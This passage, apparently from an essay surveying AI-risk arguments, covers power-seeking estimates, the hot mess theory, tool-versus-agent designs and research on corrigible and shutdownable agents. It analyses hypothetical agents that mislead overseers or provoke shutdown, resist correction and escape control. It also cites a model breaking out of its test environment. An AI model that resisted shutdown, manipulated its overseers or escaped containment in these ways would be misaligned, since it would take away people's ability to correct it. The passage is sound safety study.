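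These mechanisms affect some conditions more than others. Few customers need an AI that optimises over unlimited time, and Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power worth seeking. Companies also want products that obey the law, so demand could produce inhibitions as well as planning. Ngo adds that intelligence alone may not be enough. The human visual system does very sophisticated processing without goals of its own, and he can imagine language models that answer questions no human can but have none of his six traits.

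A developer could also split the work among several systems. Carlsmith imagines one that proposes business plans, another that predicts their earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into tasks. None of the four is trying to increase the company's earnings, but the combined system is. Splitting the work gives people more places to check it, but the whole may still have a trait that none of its parts has.

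In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares doubts that capability can be separated from planning. He considers an AI that designs molecular machines. A model trained to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme will spend most of its effort on atoms that don't affect the design. To produce a machine that works, an AI has to concentrate on the few that do, which Soares counts as planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith is sympathetic but asks whether this kind of planning would extend to seeking power. He gives the example of squirrels, though he admits he doesn't know the science: they bury nuts for the winter without taking every other step that might help them survive it. If Soares is right, "capable" and "plans" are nearly the same condition, and anyone who treats them as independent will count the same doubt twice.

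### Arguments about multiplying

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power. He gives a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true:

- 65 per cent that it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with his three properties.
- 80 per cent that there are strong incentives to build them.
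- 40 per cent that systems which would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones which would, but which still look attractive to use.
- 65 per cent that some of those in use seek power in ways that do more than \$1 trillion of damage.
- 40 per cent that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- 95 per cent that such a loss is an existential catastrophe.

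The product is about 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The way people produce estimates like this may make them too low. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given each 50 per cent. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74 per cent. Yudkowsky blames three errors. People don't revise their view of the world enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding; they overlook other routes to the same outcome; and they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky also criticised, replied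 that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

A recent exchange shows how hard the first error is to avoid. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to estimate a 2.6 per cent risk of extinction from misaligned AI. He knew of the fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage on the ones before. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that saying so is not enough. For example, the blogger gives ordinary training a 70 per cent chance of making AI safe and, if it fails, gives more sophisticated methods the same chance. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than he expected, so the second figure should arguably be lower. Harms also thinks the stages miss other routes to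 disaster, such as people gradually losing influence to AIs that outcompete them.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He calls his estimate a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He also repeated the calculation with three premises, in case the number of steps was distorting the result, and again got about 5 per cent, though he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of six.

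Short lists have the opposite problem, as he also points out, because a single premise can conceal several unlikely steps. For example, Carlsmith notes in a later essay that for AIs to take power together, they would all have to be misaligned, be able to coordinate, and prefer a deal with each other to one that left people with a real share of power. Counting many routes to disaster can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that slightly overestimating each of a large number of routes and adding them up gives a very high total.

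In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and he puts the chance of ruin above 90 per cent. But dividing survival into stages is no more reliable than dividing danger into conditions. Harms, who is himself very pessimistic, gives the example of someone who casually assigns a 99 per cent chance of surviving each of the next hundred years and so concludes that AI has a 63 per cent chance of killing everyone.

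The number of stages doesn't explain the largest disagreement, between Carlsmith and Soares, because Soares also put figures on Carlsmith's three-premise version. Carlsmith gives a 65 per cent chance that such systems become possible by 2070, a 35 per cent chance that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and a 20 per cent chance that the unsafe ones then cause a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 per cent. Soares gives 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a total of 77 per cent. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's first figure, his total would rise to about 6 per cent. Nearly all the difference comes from how hard they think it is to build a capable planner that doesn't seek power, and from what they expect to happen if people fail to build one.

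## The view that capability can come without coherence or goals

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how hard it is to build a capable planner that doesn't seek power. On the third view, a capable system may not be a persistent planner at all. This view includes three ideas, and one can accept any of them while rejecting the other two. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that intelligent things tend to be incoherent. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of limited services could do anything a single powerful agent could. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues are much more worried in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think the agents that companies are racing to build could escape human control, and they propose building a capable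 system without goals instead.

### The hot mess theory

In the usual story of an AI catastrophe, a machine far more intelligent than people relentlessly pursues a slightly wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein points out that such a machine would have to be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. He doubts that intelligence produces such coherence. Humans are apparently the smartest animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. When the language models of 2023 did something unexpected, their behaviour was poorly thought out, and a small change in the wording of the prompt could alter it. They were almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. He also argues that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very tight constraint on a system, and one that gets harder to meet as the system becomes more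 complex.

To test the idea, he surveyed 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them each listed one kind of entity, for a total of 60: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including one of the list-makers, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. He asked the first group to ignore how effectively each entity uses its intelligence. He asked the second group how well each entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself.

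Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The pattern was less clear between categories, and the raters judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may be the reason, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. This is close to Omohundro's argument that competition removes inconsistency, and it suggests that an AI might gain intelligence without losing much coherence if some process selected for both.

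The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and he calls the survey a pilot whose results are only suggestive. The disagreement probably comes from the question, which mixes having a simple goal with being well organised. A thermostat fits a single utility function almost perfectly because it does only one thing. A large hospital treats patients, trains doctors, runs research projects and tries to balance its budget. No simple goal explains all of this, but the hospital may be very well organised, and it affects the world far more than the thermostat does. A rater who focused on simple goals would rate the thermostat much more coherent than the hospital, while one who focused on organisation might not. Since intelligent things usually do more kinds of things, this ambiguity could by itself produce much of the survey's result.

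Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges a version of this problem when he says that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because people understand fewer of their actions. He proposes replacing opinions with measurements. One could measure the share of an organisation's money or staff time that doesn't serve its mission, or how much a model's performance varies when the task or the random seed changes slightly. Hägele and colleagues later took a similar approach with models in their experiments on bias and variance.

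The survey is decent evidence that scientists find it hard to describe intelligent things as pursuing one goal, but much weaker evidence that intelligent things are bad at getting what they want. An agent with many complicated goals could still meet Carlsmith's conditions for danger, which require it to make plans and follow them through.

### How a less coherent system could have more effect

Sohl-Dickstein accepts that a system might become less coherent and still get more done. He suggests that the capability a system brings to bear on an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently:

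$$E \approx C \times f.$$

Suppose an older system has a total capability of 100 and applies 80% of it coherently, so its effective capability is 80. Its successor has a total capability of 400 but applies only 30% of it coherently, so its effective capability is 120. The successor is 50% more effective even though it is less than half as coherent. It would be less effective than the older system only if its coherent fraction fell below 20%, a quarter of the older system's.

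The same thing can happen gradually. If total capability doubled every year while the coherent fraction fell by a quarter, effective capability would still grow by half every year ($2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$). After five years, the fraction would have fallen from 0.8 to about 0.19, and the system would be more than seven times as effective. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale for measuring the two quantities separately. But one can't infer falling danger from falling coherence without also knowing how fast capability is growing.

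The formula doesn't account for the rest of the system's capability. In the first example, the older system misapplies 20 units and its successor misapplies 280. An office agent that spends its misapplied effort placing orders could do a lot of damage without aiming at anything. Sohl-Dickstein expects this kind of harm from incoherent AI and compares it to industrial accidents and misinformation. He thinks it is less likely to surprise people, because they would notice the incoherence at every stage of development. A coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the goal conflicted with what people wanted.

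The formula may also overrate incoherent systems on long tasks. If a single slip ruins a 100-step plan, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a slip at each step completes the plan about 37 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance at each step, it succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. An agent that notices its slips and recovers from them will do far better, which is why Soares emphasizes recovery so heavily.

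Sohl-Dickstein also says that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, much as people form organisations to pursue a mission. If intelligence and coherence began to rise together, he would take this as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment was becoming likely.

### Broad ability from limited services

Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as translating a document, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. He calls these tasks services, and a typical service delivers a limited result, using limited resources, in a limited time. His main example is translation. A superb translation system might need to know a great deal of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering. But if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use this knowledge only to translate, and will have no goals for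 what happens after it delivers the text.

A collection of services becomes general if one of them develops new services. Suppose the office manager wants to know whether some new shelving is a fire risk, and no existing service can tell her. One system would interpret her request and ask for details. Others would propose designs for a shelving checker, build it, test it and monitor it in use. Over time such a collection could cover any task that a single general agent could perform, although no single system would pursue a goal across all those tasks.

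Drexler directly challenges Omohundro, who expects AI to improve by examining and changing itself. He argues that improvement happens in research and development, a set of separate tasks that people are already automating. A translation system doesn't need to contain the machinery for developing translation systems. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, a very intelligent system can have a goal limited in time and scope. For such a system, acquiring resources or ensuring its own survival would only make its task slower and more expensive.

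Drexler concludes that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value", since services could provide the same benefits and would be easier to check. Developers can test each component separately and use independent systems to critique one another's proposals. He grants that companies and armies may let machines make quick tactical decisions. But he sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because they are less urgent and people can compare the options that AI suggests.

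Drexler's concessions weaken this conclusion. He finds no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he admits that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He thinks someone will probably build them unless others prevent it. Services might also behave like an agent when they interact, which is Carlsmith's worry that a combined system can have traits its parts lack. Soares's doubt that capability can be separated from planning is less of a problem for Drexler. He can accept that a service must plan to design molecular machines, as long as the planning ends when the design is finished.

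### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and affordances are the means to act. A completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, a broader notion than Everitt and colleagues' measure of effort towards an assigned goal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program trained only to estimate accurately whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog is not goal-directed, but it would acquire a preference if its developers penalised mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

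They argue that an AI needs all three to cause the disasters they fear, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence, has no goals, and can do nothing except estimate probabilities. It has two components. The first generates theories that might explain the available data, and gives each theory $T$ a weight $w_T$ according to how well it predicts the data and how short it is. The second takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, and averages over the theories:

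$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_T w_T\,P(Y \mid X, T).$$

Suppose someone asks whether storing two cleaning products together will produce toxic fumes. One theory, with weight 0.9, gives a 1 per cent chance, and another, with weight 0.1, gives a 60 per cent chance. The answer is the weighted average, $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6$, or about 7 per cent. A system that adopted only the most likely theory would give 1 per cent. The most practical use of a Scientist AI may be as a "guardrail" that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those too likely to cause harm. With a threshold of 5 per cent, only the system that averages would stop the office agent from putting the two products in the same cupboard.

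Several features of the design are meant to prevent the system from developing goals. It trains on a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. Each well-posed question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory between questions. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. Theories that contain hidden agendas also start at a disadvantage, because every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight. Ten bits of concealed instructions would make a theory about a thousand times less probable before the system compared it with the data.

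These arguments are strongest for an ideal system with unlimited computing power. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had so far tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields. They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Until someone builds a Scientist AI that matches the best agents, it will be hard to know how much safety the design provides.

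Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it what a skilled purchasing manager trying to halve the office's costs would do next, have a simple program carry out the answer, add the result to the next question, and repeat. The goal is in the question, the growing record serves as a memory, and the program supplies the means to act. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and reply that a second copy of the predictor should screen the questions and answers for danger, and that security measures and laws must deal with people who remove the screen. This is a reasonable safeguard against accidents but a much weaker one against someone who steals the model. The loop would still have some advantages over an ordinary agent, because people could read its written goal and stop it by no longer asking questions. But its plans could still involve gaining power if the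 goal called for it.

### Why people build agents anyway

The idea of getting the benefits of AI without agents is older than any of these proposals. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a "tool" calculates the best option and shows it to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools.

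The argument from usefulness is mainly about delay. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to prepare a purchase and the office manager takes five minutes to approve it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process still takes just over five minutes, about half as long as before. Without her approval, it would take three seconds. As the AI improves, keeping her involved sacrifices more of the possible speedup, and she may eventually make the results worse. Gwern's example is chess played with computer assistance. The human players at first chose most of the moves, then mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

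Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think about each problem and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. An agent can also decline to act when acting doesn't help, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

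This second argument relies on a very broad idea of action. Some of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of a sentence to concentrate on, and a system can make these without having preferences about the outside world. Bengio and colleagues think even choosing experiments doesn't require an agent. Their system would suggest experiments that are likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would decide whether to run them. That may be enough for a lot of scientific work, but waiting for people to decide keeps the delay that makes tools uncompetitive. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours more autonomous systems, and think only international coordination can fully solve the problem.

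A tool might even lead its users towards agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, the tool itself is probably an especially powerful resource for carrying it out. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act.

### What the spread of agents has settled

Gwern was right that people would build agents and want to use them. In the newsletter *Import AI 441*, subtitled "My agents are working. Are yours?", Jack Clark (2026) also credited Drexler with foreseeing that the first truly powerful AI would be a set of interacting services and not a lone, inscrutable agent. These observations are compatible because an agent that completes a long software task chooses its own intermediate steps while performing a limited service for a client.

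In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of his essays, Drexler says that most "agentic" systems organise work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. He still thinks that the conditions for instrumental convergence depend on how people design AI and what tasks they give it. The commercial success of agents doesn't refute this, because customers who want an agent to finish a task may have no use for one with goals about what happens afterwards. But his 2019 picture of many specialised systems matches current AI less well, since a few general-purpose language models now provide many different services. This makes his safeguards harder to rely on, because copies of the same model are likely to miss the same problems when they check one another's work.

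Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the supplement to their book, where they claim that training for effectiveness also produces drive. As evidence, they cite a case in which o1, an OpenAI model, broke out of its test environment to repair some broken tests. The case shows that a model can take unintended steps to complete a task, but it doesn't show that the model had any goal beyond the task. The popularity of agents can't settle that question either.

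It is also unsettled whether capable systems will stay incoherent. People will use an unreliable agent if it is useful enough, which fits the idea that usefulness depends on the product of capability and coherence. But even if Sohl-Dickstein is right that intelligence alone makes a system less coherent, Carlsmith describes a commercial demand for agents that follow through on tasks, and that demand pushes toward more coherence.

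## The view that controllability must be designed in

If customers do get agents that follow through on long tasks, it will matter more whether anyone can stop those agents partway. On the fourth view, which Li and colleagues hold, an agent's good behaviour doesn't guarantee that it can be stopped. Even a well-aligned agent may ignore a stop signal. Its developers may also be wrong about how good its goals are, which is when they most need the signal to work. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. A policy can meet every condition for accepting shutdown and still do harm on average, or do good on average while violating those conditions.

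The problem doesn't arise for many existing systems. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, doesn't model the possibility of being turned off and can't prevent it, so people can stop it whatever its goals are. An agent's goals start to matter once it can interfere with its off switch. Most of the theoretical work on controllability therefore concerns corrigibility, the agent's willingness to be corrected.

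### What a corrigible agent would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of a corrigible agent. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and creates new agents.

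To make this tractable, Soares and colleagues study a single kind of correction, a shutdown button. They want a utility function that gives the agent reason to meet five requirements:

- It shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
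- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The obvious approach is to use the ordinary utility function while the button is unpressed, and to reward the agent for shutting down once someone presses it. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward, which we can call $c$. Suppose the office agent's work this week is worth 10 units of utility if nobody interrupts it, and there is an even chance that the manager will press the button. The agent could send her a misleading report, which would cut that chance to 10 per cent, or misbehave, which would raise it to 90 per cent. Either trick takes time and so reduces the value of the uninterrupted work to 9. The expected utilities are

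$$\begin{aligned}
\text{do neither:} &\quad 5 + 0.5c\\
\text{mislead her:} &\quad 8.1 + 0.1c\\
\text{misbehave:} &\quad 0.9 + 0.9c.
\end{aligned}$$

If $c$ is below 7.75, the agent does best by misleading her, and if $c$ is above 10.25, it does best by provoking her into pressing the button. It leaves her alone only when $c$ lies between these values. If the tricks reduce the agent's utility by 0.1 units instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. So the designers would have to know almost exactly how much utility the agent expects from working undisturbed, and that number will change whenever the agent gets good or bad news.

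Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson think the high-reward case could be useful. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), they defend giving an agent the goal of being shut down, which it would achieve by doing useful work. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. They accept that it would have an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but consider this less serious than Soares and colleagues do. Critics worry that the agent might behave badly on purpose to get shut down, or do great harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on.

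Another solution is to adjust the reward automatically. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction, called utility indifference, that always makes the agent's expected utility after the button is pressed equal to its expected utility without a press. Soares and colleagues prove that a version of this gives the agent no reason to sacrifice anything to change the chance of a press. But the agent then acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two new problems.

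The agent won't accept even a tiny cost to make sure that the machines it builds can also be stopped. It also has a perverse incentive to avoid bad news. Imagine that a coin toss will give the agent 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent evaluates its options on the assumption that the button stays unpressed, which would now happen only if the coin landed heads, so it values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix this. They are less hopeful about the problem with other machines, because compensating the agent for shutdown seems to cause it.

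### The off-switch game

An agent might accept shutdown if it were unsure what people wanted and treated their decisions as information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 with the off-switch game. The agent tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know whether a particular action would help. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide.

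Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones, but makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e,$$

which beats acting if $e$ is below 0.4. Even a rather careless human is worth consulting.

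If the agent learns more and becomes 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth $9 - 10e$, so it waits only if the human errs less than 10 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent sure, it waits only if the human errs less than 1 per cent of the time. In general, an agent that leans towards acting will defer only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A better-informed agent therefore has less reason to defer, but people most need control over agents that know more than they do.

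This is dangerous when the agent is confidently wrong about what counts as good. If its confidence were always justified, it would overrule people only when doing so was good for them on average. But an agent can learn a lot from people within a mistaken framework without ever questioning the framework. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and who expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It has no doubt that satisfaction is the right target, and it resists when the programmers try to stop it drugging everyone.

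Waiting can also be less attractive to the agent than in the simple game, because the human can infer something from the agent's decision to wait. Nayebi cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that when both players have private information, giving the human more of it can make the agent less willing to wait.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The agents discussed so far all maximise expected utility, but Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that apply more widely. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. At first he assumes that the agent gives up nothing by taking these actions and that they affect only the probability of a press.

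His First Theorem links preferences to behaviour. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, and five are fairly mild:

- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
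- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it ranks equally.

The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows from manipulating the button, and not about the manipulation itself.

An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this result. The Second Theorem shows that such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, where completeness means that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts before either an early or a late shutdown. For any given shutdown time, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two with a late one, it must prefer four facts with an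 early shutdown to two with a late one. By the same reasoning, each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome. Of the 36 pairs of early and late outcomes, the agent is therefore indifferent in at most 6 and has a preference in at least 30.

The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent will often interfere with its shutdown button even when doing so takes time and resources. Suppose an agent prefers finding 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to finding 5 each day, and prefers finding 5 each day to finding 5 today and then shutting down. By transitivity, it prefers 4 and then 8 to 5 and then shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to avoid shutting down tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

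An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so Thornley treats them as a list of places to look for a solution. Some options are unpromising. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless. Training an agent to dislike manipulating its button is more natural, but Thornley doubts that developers could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough, because "manipulation" is a complicated concept and nobody can reliably predict how current AI systems will behave.

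In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds the theorems less worrying. He points out that the agent in the First Theorem hasn't been asked to do anything. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but still drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways. An agent that cares about respecting people won't be indifferent to disobeying them, so it violates the theorem's sixth condition. A request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful.

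We can use the off-switch game to see how much this evidence is worth. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that its action is good, and a human who errs 20 per cent of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

If the possible gain and loss are both 10, continuing still has an expected value of nearly 4 after the request, and the agent will ignore the request if it can. But if the possible loss is 50, the request lowers the expected value of continuing from 4 to about −8, so the agent stops. Thorstad is mainly interested in catastrophes, where the losses are enormous and an emphatic request should strongly influence the agent's decision.

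Thorstad's argument works only if the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss. An agent that cares only about its stock of paper learns from the request that people object, but this gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad replies that those who expect such extreme indifference to people need to argue for it, and that the difficulty of perfect alignment doesn't establish it. This is a fair criticism of what the theorems prove, but it is less reassuring as engineering advice, because a developer who relies on the agent's concern for people is relying on the alignment that the shutdown button was supposed to back up.

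### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness, a condition that some philosophers also reject when criticising the coherence theorems. He calls a full sequence of states and actions, up to shutdown, a trajectory. He wants agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when the shutdown time is the same, but would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs with different shutdown times.

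This lack of preference has to be more robust than indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two suppliers will prefer whichever one offers a penny discount. But someone with no preference between two very different careers may still have none after one salary rises slightly. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and unlike indifference, it can exist between every early outcome and every late one.

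In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. They say this doesn't mean that an agent with no preference about when it shuts down would resist shutdown half the time. In the real world, an agent rarely chooses when to shut down. It chooses actions that change the probabilities. An agent with no preference between the outcomes would be foolish to give something up to change those probabilities, much like someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin weighted. Since resisting shutdown nearly always requires giving something up, the agent won't do it.

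A stronger condition, called Neutrality+, describes how such an agent would make decisions. Let $U_t(A)$ be the utility the agent expects from option $A$ if shutdown comes at time $t$. When two options $A$ and $B$ both leave some chance of shutdown at each time in a finite set $T$, and at no other time, the agent chooses $A$ whenever

$$\sum_{t \in T} \big(U_t(A) - U_t(B)\big) > 0.$$

The formula leaves out the probabilities of the different shutdown times, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It behaves like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die but still plans for both a short life and a long one.

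Suppose an agent is writing a legal summary. There is a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work will score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. The agent could spend some time making a late shutdown 75 per cent likely, but its scores would drop to 1 for an early shutdown and 7 for a late one. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would do it. A neutral agent would refuse, because its work would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

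### Training agents to be neutral

To produce such agents, Thornley and colleagues run the same task many times and reduce the reward for trajectory lengths that the agent has already chosen often. On run $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $v$ is

$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{v}{m},$$

where $n$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long trajectory twice gets 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times for switching. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible at that length.

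They first tried this with very simple agents that moved around a small grid. In the main version, an agent had four moves, or eight if it stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers scored neutrality from 0, if the agent always chose the same number of moves, to 1, if it chose each number half the time. They scored usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the number of moves it chose. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99 and 0.90.

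Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, went on to train neural networks on 976 grids and test them on 200 unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality under two standard learning algorithms, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. The new reward also increased usefulness, from 0.67 and 0.64 to 0.74 under both algorithms, perhaps because acting at random helps to stop an agent from memorising its training grids.

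They also fine-tuned language models, but found that the order of the options had partly caused their early results. In October 2026 they replaced those results with new experiments on four larger models, reported in an updated account of *Towards shutdownable agents*. In each of the 2,048 training questions, the model read a description of a task and chose a shutdown time and how well to do the work. On unfamiliar tasks, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning, and nearly always chose the better work.

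The more important test used questions like the one about the legal summary, where the model could accept lower scores at both shutdown times to make a late shutdown more likely. Training had included no such questions. The table shows how often the models made this trade. In the small-gain version, it raised the expected score by only about 0.4 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
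|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A fully neutral model would score 0 per cent throughout. All four models moved towards that score, which supports the claim that random choice in training leads to neutrality elsewhere. Noise alone would push the rates towards 50 per cent, and two of them fell below that, so noise doesn't fully explain the change. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to delay shutdown at least about two-thirds of the time. The tests also used written questions about imaginary tasks, and an agent that could really disable its off switch might behave differently.

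Thorstad's main objection is that the agent gives up too much. Suppose it could collect one coin before an early shutdown, or a thousand if it first pressed the delay button. The training rewards it for pressing the button in only half of its attempts, however many coins it misses. He compares this to refusing to pay tax because you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. Someone who reasons this way ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores the button's effect on how long it can work.

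Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They reply that a neutral agent can still do good work and plan for the long term, and gives up only the benefits of changing its own shutdown time. I expect that loss to be small when people decide how long the agent runs, and larger when the agent has to keep itself running, for example by renewing its own server contract.

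Another problem is that a neutral agent would create helper agents if doing so looked worthwhile at every possible shutdown time, and neutrality alone doesn't guarantee that those helpers would accept shutdown. One reply in the updated account is that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. The agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide its helpers in order to avoid an earlier shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

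### Putting deference first

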